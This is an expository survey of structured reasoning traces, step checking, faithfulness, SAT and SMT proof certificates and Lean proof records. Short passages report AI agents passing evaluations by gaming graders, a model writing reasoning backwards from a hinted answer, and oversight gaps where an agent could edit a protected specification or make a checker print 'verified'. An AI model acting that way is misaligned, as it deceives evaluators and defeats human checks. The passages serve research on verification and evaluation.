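# Structured formats for reasoning traces and step-by-step checking

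## What a structured reasoning trace is and why evaluators want one

A reasoning trace is a record of the intermediate steps between a problem and a final answer. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, routinely produce traces. Some are written in ordinary prose, which researchers call a chain of thought. Others are lines of a formal proof, or requests to run a calculator or search engine along with the results. In a structured trace, the steps follow a fixed schema so that a program can read each part. Evaluators want this format because it lets someone other than the system check each step and apply the same check to other systems.

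### One problem, three records

A shop has three boxes of twelve pencils and sells ten pencils. How many are left? The answer is 26, and there is more than one way to write down how to get there:

```
Proof
  1.  3 × 12 = 36       multiplication
  2.  36 − 10 = 26      from line 1, subtraction

Variable values
  start           boxes = 3, per_box = 12, sold = 10
  after step 1    total = 36
  after step 2    left = 26

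Tool call
  calculator("3 * 12 - 10")  →  26
```

Each of these is a trace. A step is the smallest unit that gets its own verdict, so the proof has two steps, the list of values has two, and the tool call (a request by a model to run an outside function) is one step. The checker is the program, model or person that gives the verdict. A mechanical checker is a program that decides by fixed rules.

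A mechanical checker could handle all three records, but in different ways. In the proof, it looks up the rule named at the end of the line and confirms that the line follows. The words "from line 1" are a dependency, an explicit link from a step to the earlier steps or facts that it uses. If line 1 fails, the checker can mark line 2 as resting on a failed step. The list of values records the state, meaning what is established at that point, but has no such links. The checker recomputes each state from the one before. With the tool call, the checker can run the calculator again on the same input, which confirms the 26 but doesn't show how the model arrived at the expression. Some formats combine these elements. In *VeryTrace* (2026), a scheme for turning prose reasoning into checkable form, each step takes in premises, advances the state and yields a claim.

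None of the three records covers how the model interpreted the question. If a model took "sells ten" to mean that ten more pencils arrived, it would write 36 + 10 = 46, and the arithmetic would pass a check in every format.

### Why the answer is not enough

An evaluator who sees only the answer "26" cannot tell whether the model worked it out, remembered the problem or guessed. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers who test language models, starts from this problem. One of its examples comes from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for models, and asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. To know the name, a model must have met the phrase "appeal to ignorance", because reasoning alone can't produce it. Yet developers present suites containing such questions as tests of reasoning.

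The problem persists on questions that do need working. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports on models whose training had rewarded correct final answers. Human checkers reviewed the models' answers to 146 olympiad-style mathematics problems and found 117 correct, but only 49.6% of those correct answers came with sound reasoning. In one group of 31 problems, 13 answers were correct but none of the solutions were sound.

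*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested answers and proofs separately, at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 65.6% on 400 short-answer problems and 20.0% on 30 advanced problems that required a full proof. xAI's Grok 4 scored 73.1% and 18.6%. The two sets contain different problems, and the proof set is harder on the whole, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure how many right answers had bad reasoning behind them. The 146-problem check is better evidence for that because it compares answers and reasoning on the same problems.

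These figures are out of date for the strongest systems. By March 2026, Aletheia had reached 91.9% on the same advanced proof problems, according to a leaderboard reproduced in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a run of several models on the six problems of the 2026 olympiad, where a solution earned full marks only if the argument was complete and zero if any essential step lacked a proof. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed the contest. We know its reasoning held up only because other models audited the written proofs and three former medalists reviewed the audits, which would have been impossible with just a list of final answers.

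A model that scores well on final answers can also do poorly on a related task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o4-mini, which reportedly scored 99.5% on a 2025 high-school mathematics competition. On the paper's benchmark, where models write and check small logical proofs, o4-mini usually ranked in the bottom half of 24 models.

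Agents that act on a computer can also pass evaluations in other ways without doing the work. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own agent evaluations and found that some successes came from coming across an existing solution or gaming the grader. The scores alone had not revealed these cases.

### Why a program cannot simply read the prose

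Most models already write out their working, but it is hard to check step by step, first because prose has no fixed step boundaries. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a typical workaround. A program cuts the text at marker words such as "Therefore" and "However" and merges any fragment shorter than 100 characters. For every pair of steps, a small language model then estimates whether the later one depends on the earlier, and how strongly. On one model's traces, the cuts agreed 91.5% with those made by a different model. That is decent agreement, but it doesn't show that either set of cuts is correct, because the model that wrote the traces never marked any steps.

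Prose also leaves things out. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step of a chain of thought into formal logic and passes it to a solver, a program that works out whether a statement follows from others. In one example, about eligibility for a benefit, the chain of thought says that Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, so he is at most 18 in 2023, so he qualifies. A human reader would probably accept this, but the translation fails at first because the vocabulary built up from the first sentence has no term for "age" or for the current year. A language model therefore extends the vocabulary. The solver still cannot get from the birth year to the age, because nobody has stated that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The language model proposes this missing premise, and the solver checks the step again.

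Feng and colleagues make a small slip in this example. They write that if the step had said "at most 15", the solver would find a contradiction. Under their own formula, the claim would lack support but not cause a contradiction, because a ceiling of 18 is compatible with a ceiling of 15. The slip is easy to miss in prose but obvious in an inequality, which shows why the formal version is worth having.

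In Feng and colleagues' experiments, 45.2% of traces passed on a set of logic puzzles, 25.3% on biomedical questions and 15.2% on tax-law questions, although between 76% and 81% of the answers were right. Without the stage that supplies missing premises, the pass rates fell to between 0.6% and 3.3%. A trace can fail even when its reasoning is sound. The most common failure was a step for which the method found no sufficient premises, but some steps could not be translated into formal logic at all. As the researchers acknowledge, the translating model can also misread a sentence or invent a poor premise, so a pass proves only that the translation follows from the premises the solver received.

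### Validity and faithfulness

A trace can pass every check and still be wrong about how the system got its answer. Nwadike and colleagues therefore distinguish validity from faithfulness. A trace is valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. It is faithful when it reflects what the system relied on to reach its answer.

A model's written steps can be correct without describing how it reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths, one that roughly estimated the total and one that worked out the last digit exactly, which combined to give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and so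 on. Any checker would pass that method because the arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't match the computation the researchers observed.

The explanation in that case came after the answer, on request, but working written before the answer can have the same fault. When the researchers gave Claude a hint about the answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number. When it solved an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64, they found internal signs of the step it had written down, which was taking the square root of 64.

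For the reverse case, suppose a model works out 3 × 12 as 38 in the pencil problem, uses the 38 in the next line and answers 28. The trace is invalid from its first step, but it is also faithful, which makes it useful because a reader can see where the 28 came from. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 traces from four models and found that such combinations are common. Of the traces with a wrong answer, the experts judged 189 faithful and 204 unfaithful. Of those with a right answer, they judged 605 faithful and 185 unfaithful.

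The experts could not observe the models' internal computation, so they relied on signs in the text, most often a skipped step. A skipped step leaves a gap in the argument whether or not the model relied on something unwritten, so the "unfaithful" label probably also covers some arguments that are merely invalid. Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by altering a step and checking whether the answer changes.

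### Evidence levels and advice to benchmark makers

Nwadike and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a claim about reasoning should rate the strength of the evidence on a three-level scale.

At Level 0 the evaluator reports only whether final answers were correct. This is evidence that the system can do the task. The report should still give the prompt format, sampling settings, number of attempts, token limit and any tools the model could use, so that the numbers can be compared. At Level 1 the evaluator also publishes traces but does not test them. Readers can count steps or tool calls but can learn little else from the traces, because the model may have written them to fit answers it already had. At Level 2 a checker passes or fails each step, and the evaluator reports the answer score along with a measure of validity, such as the share of steps that pass or the share of problems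 in which every step passes.

Level 2 covers both a proof accepted by a mechanical checker and an essay that another language model has marked against a rubric. Nwadike and colleagues recommend measuring faithfulness "whenever feasible" but don't require it for Level 2, so a Level 2 result could rest entirely on unfaithful traces like the carried 1.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, treat outcomes, traces and step checks as complementary kinds of evidence rather than as levels, with each supporting a different claim. They argue that even a trace with a perfect step score doesn't show whether the system would have revised an early hypothesis if later evidence had contradicted it. To find out, an evaluator has to change the evidence and run the system again.

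Nwadike and colleagues close with four recommendations for the makers of reasoning benchmarks. The first is to release a generator that produces new problems of the same kind, with some of its random seeds held back so that models cannot have seen the test. The second is to include a checker, so that every group computes validity the same way. The third is to specify a structured format for the intermediate work, and the fourth is to require a report of the conditions and budgets under which the model ran. They think a benchmark that cannot support such checks should be described as a test of task performance, not as strong evidence of reasoning.

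The proposal names kinds of artifact (proof steps, symbolic states, tool-call logs) but defines no schema for any of them. It doesn't specify which fields a step must have, where one step ends and the next begins, or how a step should cite another. Two benchmarks could both follow the advice and still produce traces that no single checker could read. This gap is easy enough to fill within one narrow domain. Arkoudas and Batzoglou have models write proofs in a small logical language whose description fits in a short prompt, and their checker ignores trivial notation slips and reports the first real error.

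Nwadike and colleagues prefer a mechanical check to a judge with a rubric wherever one is possible, because it tests the step itself rather than whether the step looks plausible. Such checks include verifying arithmetic, testing constraints, checking proofs and replaying tool calls. They accept rubric-based judging as a fallback, provided the evaluator discloses this and treats the result as weaker evidence.

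*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) gives an example of what worries evaluators. Human graders had given a flawed proof 2 points out of 7. A language model that read the proof without a marking scheme gave it an average of 1.94 over 16 attempts, but when given the full scheme, it awarded 7 every time. The proof misused the techniques listed in the scheme, and the model matched the keywords. This was one proof, and the fault occurs mainly in smaller models. The study found that the scheme informed a frontier grader's verdict without overriding its judgment of the whole argument. Still, outsiders have to take even a better model's verdict on trust, whereas anyone can read a mechanical checker's rules and run it again.

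## Proof logs written by automated solvers

For more than a decade, some programs have written logs for mechanical checkers. The best established are SAT (satisfiability) solvers, which take a formula whose variables can each be true or false and look for values that make the whole formula true. Engineers use them to look for faults in hardware designs, and mathematicians use them to settle questions about finite patterns.

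The formula is a list of clauses, all of which must hold. A clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation, so x ∨ ¬y holds if x is true or y is false. When a solver answers "satisfiable", it prints the values it found, and anyone can check them by substituting them into the clauses. An "unsatisfiable" answer has no such values to check, and trying every assignment is impractical because n variables have 2ⁿ possible assignments and modern solvers handle problems with millions of variables.

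People often rely on a solver's "unsatisfiable" answers, which they cannot inspect directly. Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that in a security analysis, such an answer may mean that no attack path exists. Philipp's tests found wrong "unsatisfiable" answers in several solvers, including Microsoft's z3. A solver can guard against this by writing a certificate, a record that a mechanical checker can use to confirm the result without trusting the solver.

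### A refutation in two steps

A SAT certificate is mostly a list of new clauses, which the checker tests by unit propagation. A clause is unit when all its literals but one are false, so the remaining literal must be true. Unit propagation makes that literal true, looks for other clauses that become unit as a result, and repeats. It stops when nothing more changes or when every literal in some clause is false, which is a conflict.

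To test a new clause, the checker assumes the clause is false and performs unit propagation. If it reaches a conflict, the clause follows from the earlier ones. This test is called reverse unit propagation (RUP).

Philipp gives a small example with four clauses that cannot all hold. Two common formats, DRAT and LRAT, record its refutation differently:

```
Clauses            DRAT log       LRAT log
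1.  x ∨ y          x              5.  x          hints 1, 2
2.  x ∨ ¬y         (empty)        6.  (empty)    hints 5, 3, 4
3.  ¬x ∨ y
4.  ¬x ∨ ¬y
```

Step 5 adds the clause x. To verify it, the checker assumes x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes both literals of clause 2 false, so x must be true. Step 6 adds the empty clause, which has no literals and so is always false. Clause 5 forces x, clause 3 forces y, and clause 4 is then false. The original four clauses are therefore unsatisfiable.

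The DRAT log contains the same two clauses without the hints. To confirm the first one, a DRAT checker has to search the whole formula for clauses that have become unit. That is easy with four clauses, but *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced LRAT, reports that a single step can require thousands of propagations in practice. An LRAT log lists the clauses to visit in the order in which they become unit, so the checker doesn't have to search. The hints are dependencies in the sense used earlier.

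A checker that doesn't search can be a program short enough for people to prove correct. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built two such checkers in the theorem-proving systems Coq and ACL2.

### Deletions and steps that do not follow

Solvers also delete clauses they no longer need and record the deletions in the log. After step 5 above, clauses 1 and 2 are redundant because x satisfies both. An LRAT log could then continue with the line `5 d 1 2 0`, where the final 0 marks the end of the list. The checker accepts any deletion without testing it, because removing a constraint can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

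Deletions keep the checker's working set small. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) examines a 491 GB certificate in which the number of clauses in use at once never exceeded 0.20% of the total added.

Some solving techniques add clauses that do not follow from the formula. For example, if the only clause is x ∨ y, a solver may add the clause x, even though the formula allows x to be false when y is true. The new clause rules out some solutions but leaves at least one. A proof of unsatisfiability only requires that each step keep a satisfiable formula satisfiable, since the empty clause can then appear only if the original formula was unsatisfiable.

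The rule for such steps is resolution asymmetric tautology (RAT). The solver picks one literal of the new clause as the pivot. For each existing clause that contains the pivot's negation, the checker joins the new clause to the rest of that clause and tests the result by unit propagation. In the example, no clause contains ¬x, so the checker has nothing to test.

The rule is safe because any assignment that satisfies the formula but makes the new clause false can be changed to satisfy both by flipping the pivot to true. The flip makes the new clause true and could only break clauses that contain the negated pivot. For each of those clauses, the rule's test ensures that either the new clause or the rest of that clause was true before the flip. Since the new clause was false, the rest of that clause was true, and it stays true after the flip.

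An LRAT log also lists the clauses needed for each check. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues give the line `9 1 0 -2 6 8 -5 1 8 -7 6 1 0` for a formula with eight clauses. The line adds clause 9, which contains only the pivot, x₁. The negative numbers identify the three clauses that contain the negated pivot (2, 5 and 7), and the positive numbers after each are its propagation hints. Clause 2 is ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃, so the checker assumes that x₁ is false, x₂ is true and x₃ is false. Clause 6 then forces x₄ to be true, which makes clause 8 false.

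A RUP step depends only on the clauses in its hints, but a RAT step depends on the whole current formula, because any clause with the negated pivot could make it invalid. Philipp's fast checker therefore tests steps in parallel when they are all RUP steps, and switches to checking in sequence when it reaches a RAT step.

### Filling in the hints

DRAT spread because solvers can write it with almost no extra work. Whenever a solver learns a clause, it copies the clause to a file. This leaves more work for the checker. *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (Baek, Carneiro and Heule, 2021) estimates that checking a DRAT log takes roughly twice as long as solving the problem, while checking an LRAT log takes almost no time.

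The usual compromise is elaboration, which fills in the details that a short log leaves out so that a simpler checker can read it. A fast program such as DRAT-trim searches for the missing hints and writes an LRAT log, and a small verified checker then reads only the LRAT log. Nobody has to trust DRAT-trim, because a wrong hint would make the verified checker reject the log. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues observe that DRAT-trim could even turn an incorrect DRAT log into a correct LRAT log, which would be harmless.

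An elaborated proof is valid, but it is no longer a faithful record of how the solver reached its answer. The elaborator drops clauses that the final contradiction never used, and the hints it finds may differ from the steps the solver took.

The search also recovers information that the solver had when it derived each clause but did not record. Baek and colleagues designed FRAT to keep some of that information. A FRAT log gives every clause an identifier and may include hints for a step. It ends with a list of the clauses still in use, which lets the elaborator read the log backwards. Starting from the empty clause, the elaborator marks the clauses that each step needed and skips any clause that is still unmarked when it gets there. A second pass restores the order and renumbers the clauses. Neither pass holds the entire proof in memory.

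Optional hints are useful because making a solver produce complete hints takes a lot of programming. CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, had more than 30 places in its code that added clauses. Baek and colleagues counted how often each place was active and wrote hints for the busiest third or so. They then compared the modified solver and their elaborator with ordinary CaDiCaL and DRAT-trim on 96 unsatisfiable problems.

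The median elaboration time fell by 84%, and the median peak memory was 5.4% of what the DRAT tools needed. The solver ran about 6% slower, but on the median problem, solving and elaborating together took 53.6% as long. When the researchers stripped out all the hints and repeated the test with an improved elaborator, the speed gain disappeared, so it had come from the hints. The memory gain remained because it came from the two-pass design.

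These results date from 2021, and the tools have since changed. In 2016 Cruz-Filipe and colleagues expected that writing LRAT directly from a solver would add significant overhead and might need complicated code. Pollitt's *Efficient Proof Checking* (2023) describes a version of CaDiCaL that writes LRAT directly, so that solver doesn't need a separate elaboration step. Other solvers still write DRAT. Philipp's test set includes DRAT logs from the solver Kissat, which DRAT-trim had converted.

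### How the SAT Competition chose its formats

The SAT Competition, the field's main contest, has required proofs in its "unsatisfiable" tracks since 2013. It accepted several formats that year, but every entrant used a format based on RUP, according to the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014). From 2014 the organizers supported only DRAT, which also covers the older RUP formats. The main track began requiring proofs in 2016, according to *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (2025).

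Resolution proofs had been an alternative. They state how to combine earlier clauses to get each new one, and they are easy to check. The *Certified UNSAT* rules for 2020 explain that the contest had dropped them because no recent entrant wanted to supply them, as they were too complicated to produce and took too much space to store. The format that prevailed suited solver developers, and checker developers had to deal with the consequences.

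The SAT Competition accepted only DRAT proofs until 2023. Its *Call for Verified Proof Checkers* (2022) invited new formats, each of which had to come with a formally verified checker or chain of tools. The checker had to run in time polynomial in the size of the formula and the proof. This limit stops a solver from leaving the hard part of the search to the checker.

The rules for 2026 offer three routes. A solver in the main track writes a file called `proof.out`, and its authors choose DPR, GRAT or VeriPB, according to the SAT Competition's *Output Format* page:

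- DPR extends DRAT with a stronger rule for adding clauses, so DRAT logs still work. The program dpr-trim elaborates the log, and a verified checker called cake_lpr checks the result.
- GRAT uses its own elaborator, gratgen, to produce a log with hints similar to LRAT's, which a verified checker then reads.
- VeriPB works with inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, and a verified program called CakePB does the final check.

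The choice carries some risk because an incorrect proof disqualifies the solver, according to the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*. In 2025, if checking ran out of time, the problem only counted as unsolved, and the checking tools had 45,000 seconds compared with the solver's 5,000, according to Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*. The ranking used only the solver's time, so a team gained little by making its log easier to check.

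Codel and colleagues reported that checking took about as long as solving, but that LRAT checking was much faster. They asked whether a future track should combine solving and checking times. They also reported that memory ran short on some big proofs after the contest moved from 128 GB machines to 30 GB ones.

### Alethe and richer kinds of reasoning

SMT solvers (short for satisfiability modulo theories) handle formulas that also involve numbers, equality, functions and so on. Given a = b, b = c and a ≠ c, a plain SAT solver would treat the three statements as unrelated variables and find no conflict. An SMT solver knows that equality carries over, so its log has to be able to express that step. In Alethe, a format for SMT proofs, the refutation could look like this:

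```
(assume h1 (= a b))
(assume h2 (= b c))
(assume h3 (not (= a c)))
(step t1 (cl (= a c))  :premises (h1 h2)  :rule trans)
(step t2 (cl)          :premises (t1 h3)  :rule resolution)
```

The `assume` lines bring in statements from the problem. Each `step` line has a name, the clause it derives (after `cl`), its premises and the rule that justifies it. The last step derives the empty clause. An LRAT checker needs only the RUP and RAT tests, but an Alethe checker has to implement many more rules.

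Alethe began as the output of one solver, veriT. In *Alethe*, Schurr, Barbosa and colleagues (2021) set out to make it usable by other solvers and found that solvers differ in how much detail they can supply. For example, the rule `trans` chains equalities together. The solver cvc5 lists the equalities in order and writes each in the right direction (a = b, b = c, c = d), so a checker can read straight through them. veriT also lists them in order but may reverse some. The loosest version of the rule allows any order and any direction.

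The strict version of a rule is the easiest to check but the hardest to produce, because solvers often swap the sides of an equality internally without recording it. Getting cvc5 to produce strict steps took several months. Schurr and colleagues concluded that the format had to allow both coarse and fine steps, with an optional annotation to show which version of a rule a step uses.

An elaborator can turn a coarse `trans` step into fine ones by reordering the premises and adding steps that reverse an equality. Other coarse steps leave out much more detail. veriT once had rules that combined several simplifications into one step, and its developers had to split them up so that the proof assistant Isabelle could reconstruct the proofs. In the worst case, filling in a coarse step can be as hard as solving an SMT problem, and the log then saves the checker no work.

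Alethe also has no counterpart to the RAT rule. Solvers often use symmetry breaking, which adds clauses that rule out solutions symmetric to others. These clauses preserve satisfiability but do not follow from the formula, and Schurr and colleagues did not know how to add such clauses in SMT.

The standard checker for Alethe is Carcara, which can also expand coarse steps into more detailed ones. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, consider it more trustworthy than most neural network verifiers, including their own tool PICID, because it has far less code than PICID and does exact arithmetic. Such verifiers prove, for example, that a network's output stays within a given range for every input in some region. PICID merges LRAT logs from CaDiCaL with arithmetic proofs from another tool into one Alethe file, and more than 99% of its proofs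 passed. On the one problem where PICID gave a wrong answer, the check identified steps that could have caused the error. The proofs leave out PICID's preprocessing, so checking them would not reveal an error made while simplifying the original problem.

Developers of SMT solvers have had less pressure to agree on a proof format. SMT-COMP (2026), the annual contest for these solvers, lists five tracks, and none is for proofs. An earlier edition had an exhibition track for proofs, in which each team supplied a checker for its own format.

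### Certificates too large to keep

The certificates can be enormous. In the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, the task is to colour every whole number red or blue so that no a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is impossible, and the DRAT proof takes up almost 200 TB. The researchers published a 68 GB archive of the cases instead, but the link was dead when Szeider checked it in August 2026.

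Checking a proof log while the solver writes it avoids having to store the log. Heule and Scheucher (2024), in *Happy Ending*, used this approach to prove that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Lammich's *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* describes a formally verified LRAT checker that can run alongside a solver. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) announces verified checking during the run for solvers that share clauses while working on one problem across many machines.

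Szeider's 2026 tool, lrat-catcher, turns a solver's certificate into a theorem in Lean, a proof assistant in which a small kernel checks every proof. Other proofs can use this theorem directly, unlike the verdict that a checker normally prints. Lean reads the certificate in blocks, checking and then discarding each one. Szeider proved in Lean that this procedure is sound for any stream of data, so a damaged certificate can make the check fail but cannot produce a false theorem. Szeider also introduced thirteen faults on purpose, such as swapped sections and altered hints, and all of them stopped the import.

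Lean runs the checker as compiled code and records the result as an axiom, because replaying the certificate in its kernel would take too much memory. A reader therefore has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Importing a 276 MB certificate took about 15 times the processor time of Lammich's checker. When the tool regularly cleared the gaps that deleted clauses leave, peak memory use on the 491 GB certificate fell from 23.0 GB to 3.67 GB, but processor time rose by 45%.

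The largest completed import concerns a van der Waerden number. Every colouring of the numbers from 1 to 312 in red and blue contains three evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones, and 312 is the smallest number for which this holds. The solvers wrote 25.9 TB of certificates, none of which remained on disk afterwards. Solving took 4,045 processor hours and importing took 1,087.

Szeider also solved the hexagon problem again and streamed 174 TB of certificates, covering 312,418 cases, without failure. The run did not yield a finished theorem because it used an earlier version of the tool, which gave every stream the same name inside Lean, and the resulting axioms contradict one another when combined. Repairing this would mean solving all the cases again, because the certificates no longer exist. Anyone who wants to check a streamed proof with a different program would also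 have to run the solver again.

### Checkers that need checking

A bug in a checker can make it accept an invalid certificate. Philipp tested existing checkers against newly verified ones and found that three of the existing checkers accepted "proofs" that satisfiable formulas were unsatisfiable. One, lrat-check, accepted an empty clause with no hints. Another, lrat-trim, could accept a false proof because of a clause that is always true. The third, DRAT-trim, treated a number with a leading zero as octal, so it read −010 as −8. It therefore reported a contradiction in a formula that only required variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false.

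AI agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs for the verified checkers in that comparison. A human reviewed only the specifications, which state what a checker must guarantee. For each format, agents wrote a specification in Isabelle and proved that a checker following it accepts only correct results. Isabelle then generated a slow reference checker from this work. Separate agents wrote a fast version in Rust and proved it correct with Verus, a program verifier. All formats had two checkers except those for bit-vector and floating-point problems, which had only one. The agents writing the code were not supposed to edit a specification once reviewers had approved it.

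Verus relies on z3, one of the solvers Philipp had set out not to trust. The agents therefore extended z3 to write certificates, and their checkers confirmed all 3,726 queries that Verus sent to z3 for 20 packages of code, including the checkers. The packages were all written by Philipp or the agents, so this result doesn't show how the system would do on other people's code.

The fast LRAT checker accepted all 206 proofs in its test set. On the larger proofs, it matched the speed of the unverified lrat-trim when using one processor thread and took 38% of lrat-trim's time when using eight. It was about eight times faster than cake_lpr, but cake_lpr's guarantee is stronger because it covers the machine code that runs.

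Philipp then planted defects to see which would go undetected. The verified LRAT checker rejected all five false certificates, but the tools around the checkers had six gaps. One gap let an agent change a protected specification with an ordinary shell command. In another, changing a few lines of the unverified code that prints results made a checker print "verified" for a proof it had rejected. Philipp closed the gaps the tests found, but the protective tools still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could find another way around them.

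Even a correct checker can accept a proof of the wrong problem. The solver Sundance ignored commands to set aside part of the input, and so found a contradiction in statements that no longer applied. Its proof was valid for the problem as it had read it, and Philipp's LRAT checker accepted it. Philipp's SMT checkers guard against this by reading the original input themselves and accepting a certificate only if its assumptions appear there.

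## Proofs and proof states in proof assistants

Proof assistants cover mathematics in general, whereas a SAT certificate can express only facts about true-or-false variables, and Alethe adds only the kinds of reasoning that SMT solvers use. A person or model writes definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and a program checks the proofs against fixed rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) names Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and several other proof assistants, but concentrates on Lean because it is the most popular among mathematicians. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, and a new proof can use any of them.

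### Three records of one proof

Lean produces three records of a proof: a script, a series of goal states and a proof term. One example is the proof that "p and q" implies "q and p", where p and q are any two statements. In Lean's notation, ∧ means "and", → means "implies", and ⊢ comes before what is still to be proved.

```
Tactic script                        Goals after each line

theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) :
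    p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by              ⊢ p ∧ q → q ∧ p
  intro h                            h : p ∧ q  ⊢ q ∧ p
  constructor                        h : p ∧ q  ⊢ q
                                     h : p ∧ q  ⊢ p
  exact h.right                      h : p ∧ q  ⊢ p
  exact h.left                       no goals

Proof term
  fun p q h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The person or model writes the script of tactics, which are commands that change what is left to prove. Here, `intro h` assumes "p and q" and names the assumption h, which leaves "q and p" as the goal. `constructor` splits that goal into q and p. The second half of h proves q, and the first half proves p.

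The script doesn't contain the goal states. Lean computes them as it runs each tactic, and an editor displays them beside the code. In the talk *Lean*, the system's creator, de Moura (2026), compares proving a theorem to playing a game in which the goals are the board and the tactics are the moves. Someone who has only the script has to work out the goals at each step from the tactics.

Running the script also builds the proof term. Lean uses type theory, in which every object has a type. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. The term above is therefore a function that takes the pair h and returns its halves in the opposite order.

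A small program called the kernel receives only the term, not the script, and checks it by working out the type of each part. Since h has type p ∧ q, `h.right` has type q and `h.left` has type p. `And.intro` joins them into an object of type q ∧ p, so the whole function has the type that the theorem states.

This separation matters more with powerful tactics. `linarith`, for example, searches for a combination of known inequalities that proves the goal. The script records only `linarith`, while the term contains the full combination, much as an LRAT log contains the hints that a DRAT log leaves out. A bug in `linarith` could produce a bad term, but the kernel would reject it.

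### Failed tactics and marked gaps

When Lean accepts a tactic, it guarantees that proving all the new goals proves the old one. When a tactic fails, Lean marks its position in the file. If `exact h.left` came before `exact h.right` in `and_swap`, Lean would underline `h.left` and report that it proves p where the goal is q. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) shows the same thing in a screenshot of an unfinished proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, where a single `exact` command on line 14 is underlined in red.

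The marked line is where the proof failed, but the mistake may have come earlier. Suppose the goal is "p or q" and the only known fact is q. Lean accepts a tactic that reduces the goal to p, because proving p would be enough, and reports an error only when a later tactic fails to prove p. A person has to read back through the goal states to find the wrong decision.

A Lean user who can't finish part of a proof can write `sorry` there. Lean then treats that goal as closed, checks everything else and issues a warning. In the proof term, Lean fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can stand in for a proof of any statement.

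A gap in a proof can be easy to miss when it is in another theorem that the proof relies on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that the editor puts double blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it. A theorem with its own `sorry` doesn't get the marks, but a theorem that relies on an unfinished lemma does. `#print axioms` checks all of a theorem's dependencies, including indirect ones, and lists `sorryAx` if any of them has a gap.

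Marked gaps let many people work on one proof at once. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), de Moura likens the mathematician to a program manager who sets a project's structure while people around the world fill the gaps. Each contributor can use a lemma whose proof is still `sorry`, and Lean checks that the pieces fit together before all the proofs are complete.

### Tools that export the records

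Programs that search for proofs need the goal states as data. They often get them from the Lean REPL (read-eval-print loop), which takes Lean code and returns any errors with their positions. For each `sorry`, it also returns the goal at that point and a number that identifies the proof state. A program can then send one tactic to that state and use the new goals it gets back to choose its next step. It can also return to an earlier state and try something else.

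*AXLE*, a set of tools from the AI company Axiom Math, works on whole files. It can extract individual theorems from a file, or turn an existing library into a set of exercises by replacing finished proofs with `sorry`. Programs can call it from Python or over the web.

Other tools export proof terms. For example, lean4export writes them in a plain format that a checker written in another programming language can read. The exported term is enough for checking, but it omits the goal states and doesn't show which tactic produced which part, so the argument is hard for a person to follow. A simpler tool, lean4checker, reads the files that Lean saves when it builds a project and sends their contents through the kernel again. This catches theorems that some code added without passing them to the kernel.

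In principle, anyone can repeat these checks, but checking large proofs requires powerful computers. In September 2026, Anthropic released a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, a mathematician describes trying to build the proof and quickly running out of memory. The build succeeded after Anthropic lent the mathematician a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

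### What acceptance establishes

If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms that the proof uses. `and_swap` uses none. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on up to three standard axioms:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once they have been grouped together.
- `Classical.choice` picks an object from any type that has at least one.

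The script may not show which axioms a proof needs. In an example in Lean's documentation, a short tactic proof about odd numbers generates a term that relies on three axioms.

According to the Lean Language Reference, any other name in the list needs an explanation. It may be `sorryAx` or an extra assumption the author declared. A name containing `_native` marks a result from compiled code, as in Szeider's imports of SAT certificates. Independent checkers can't confirm such a step because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

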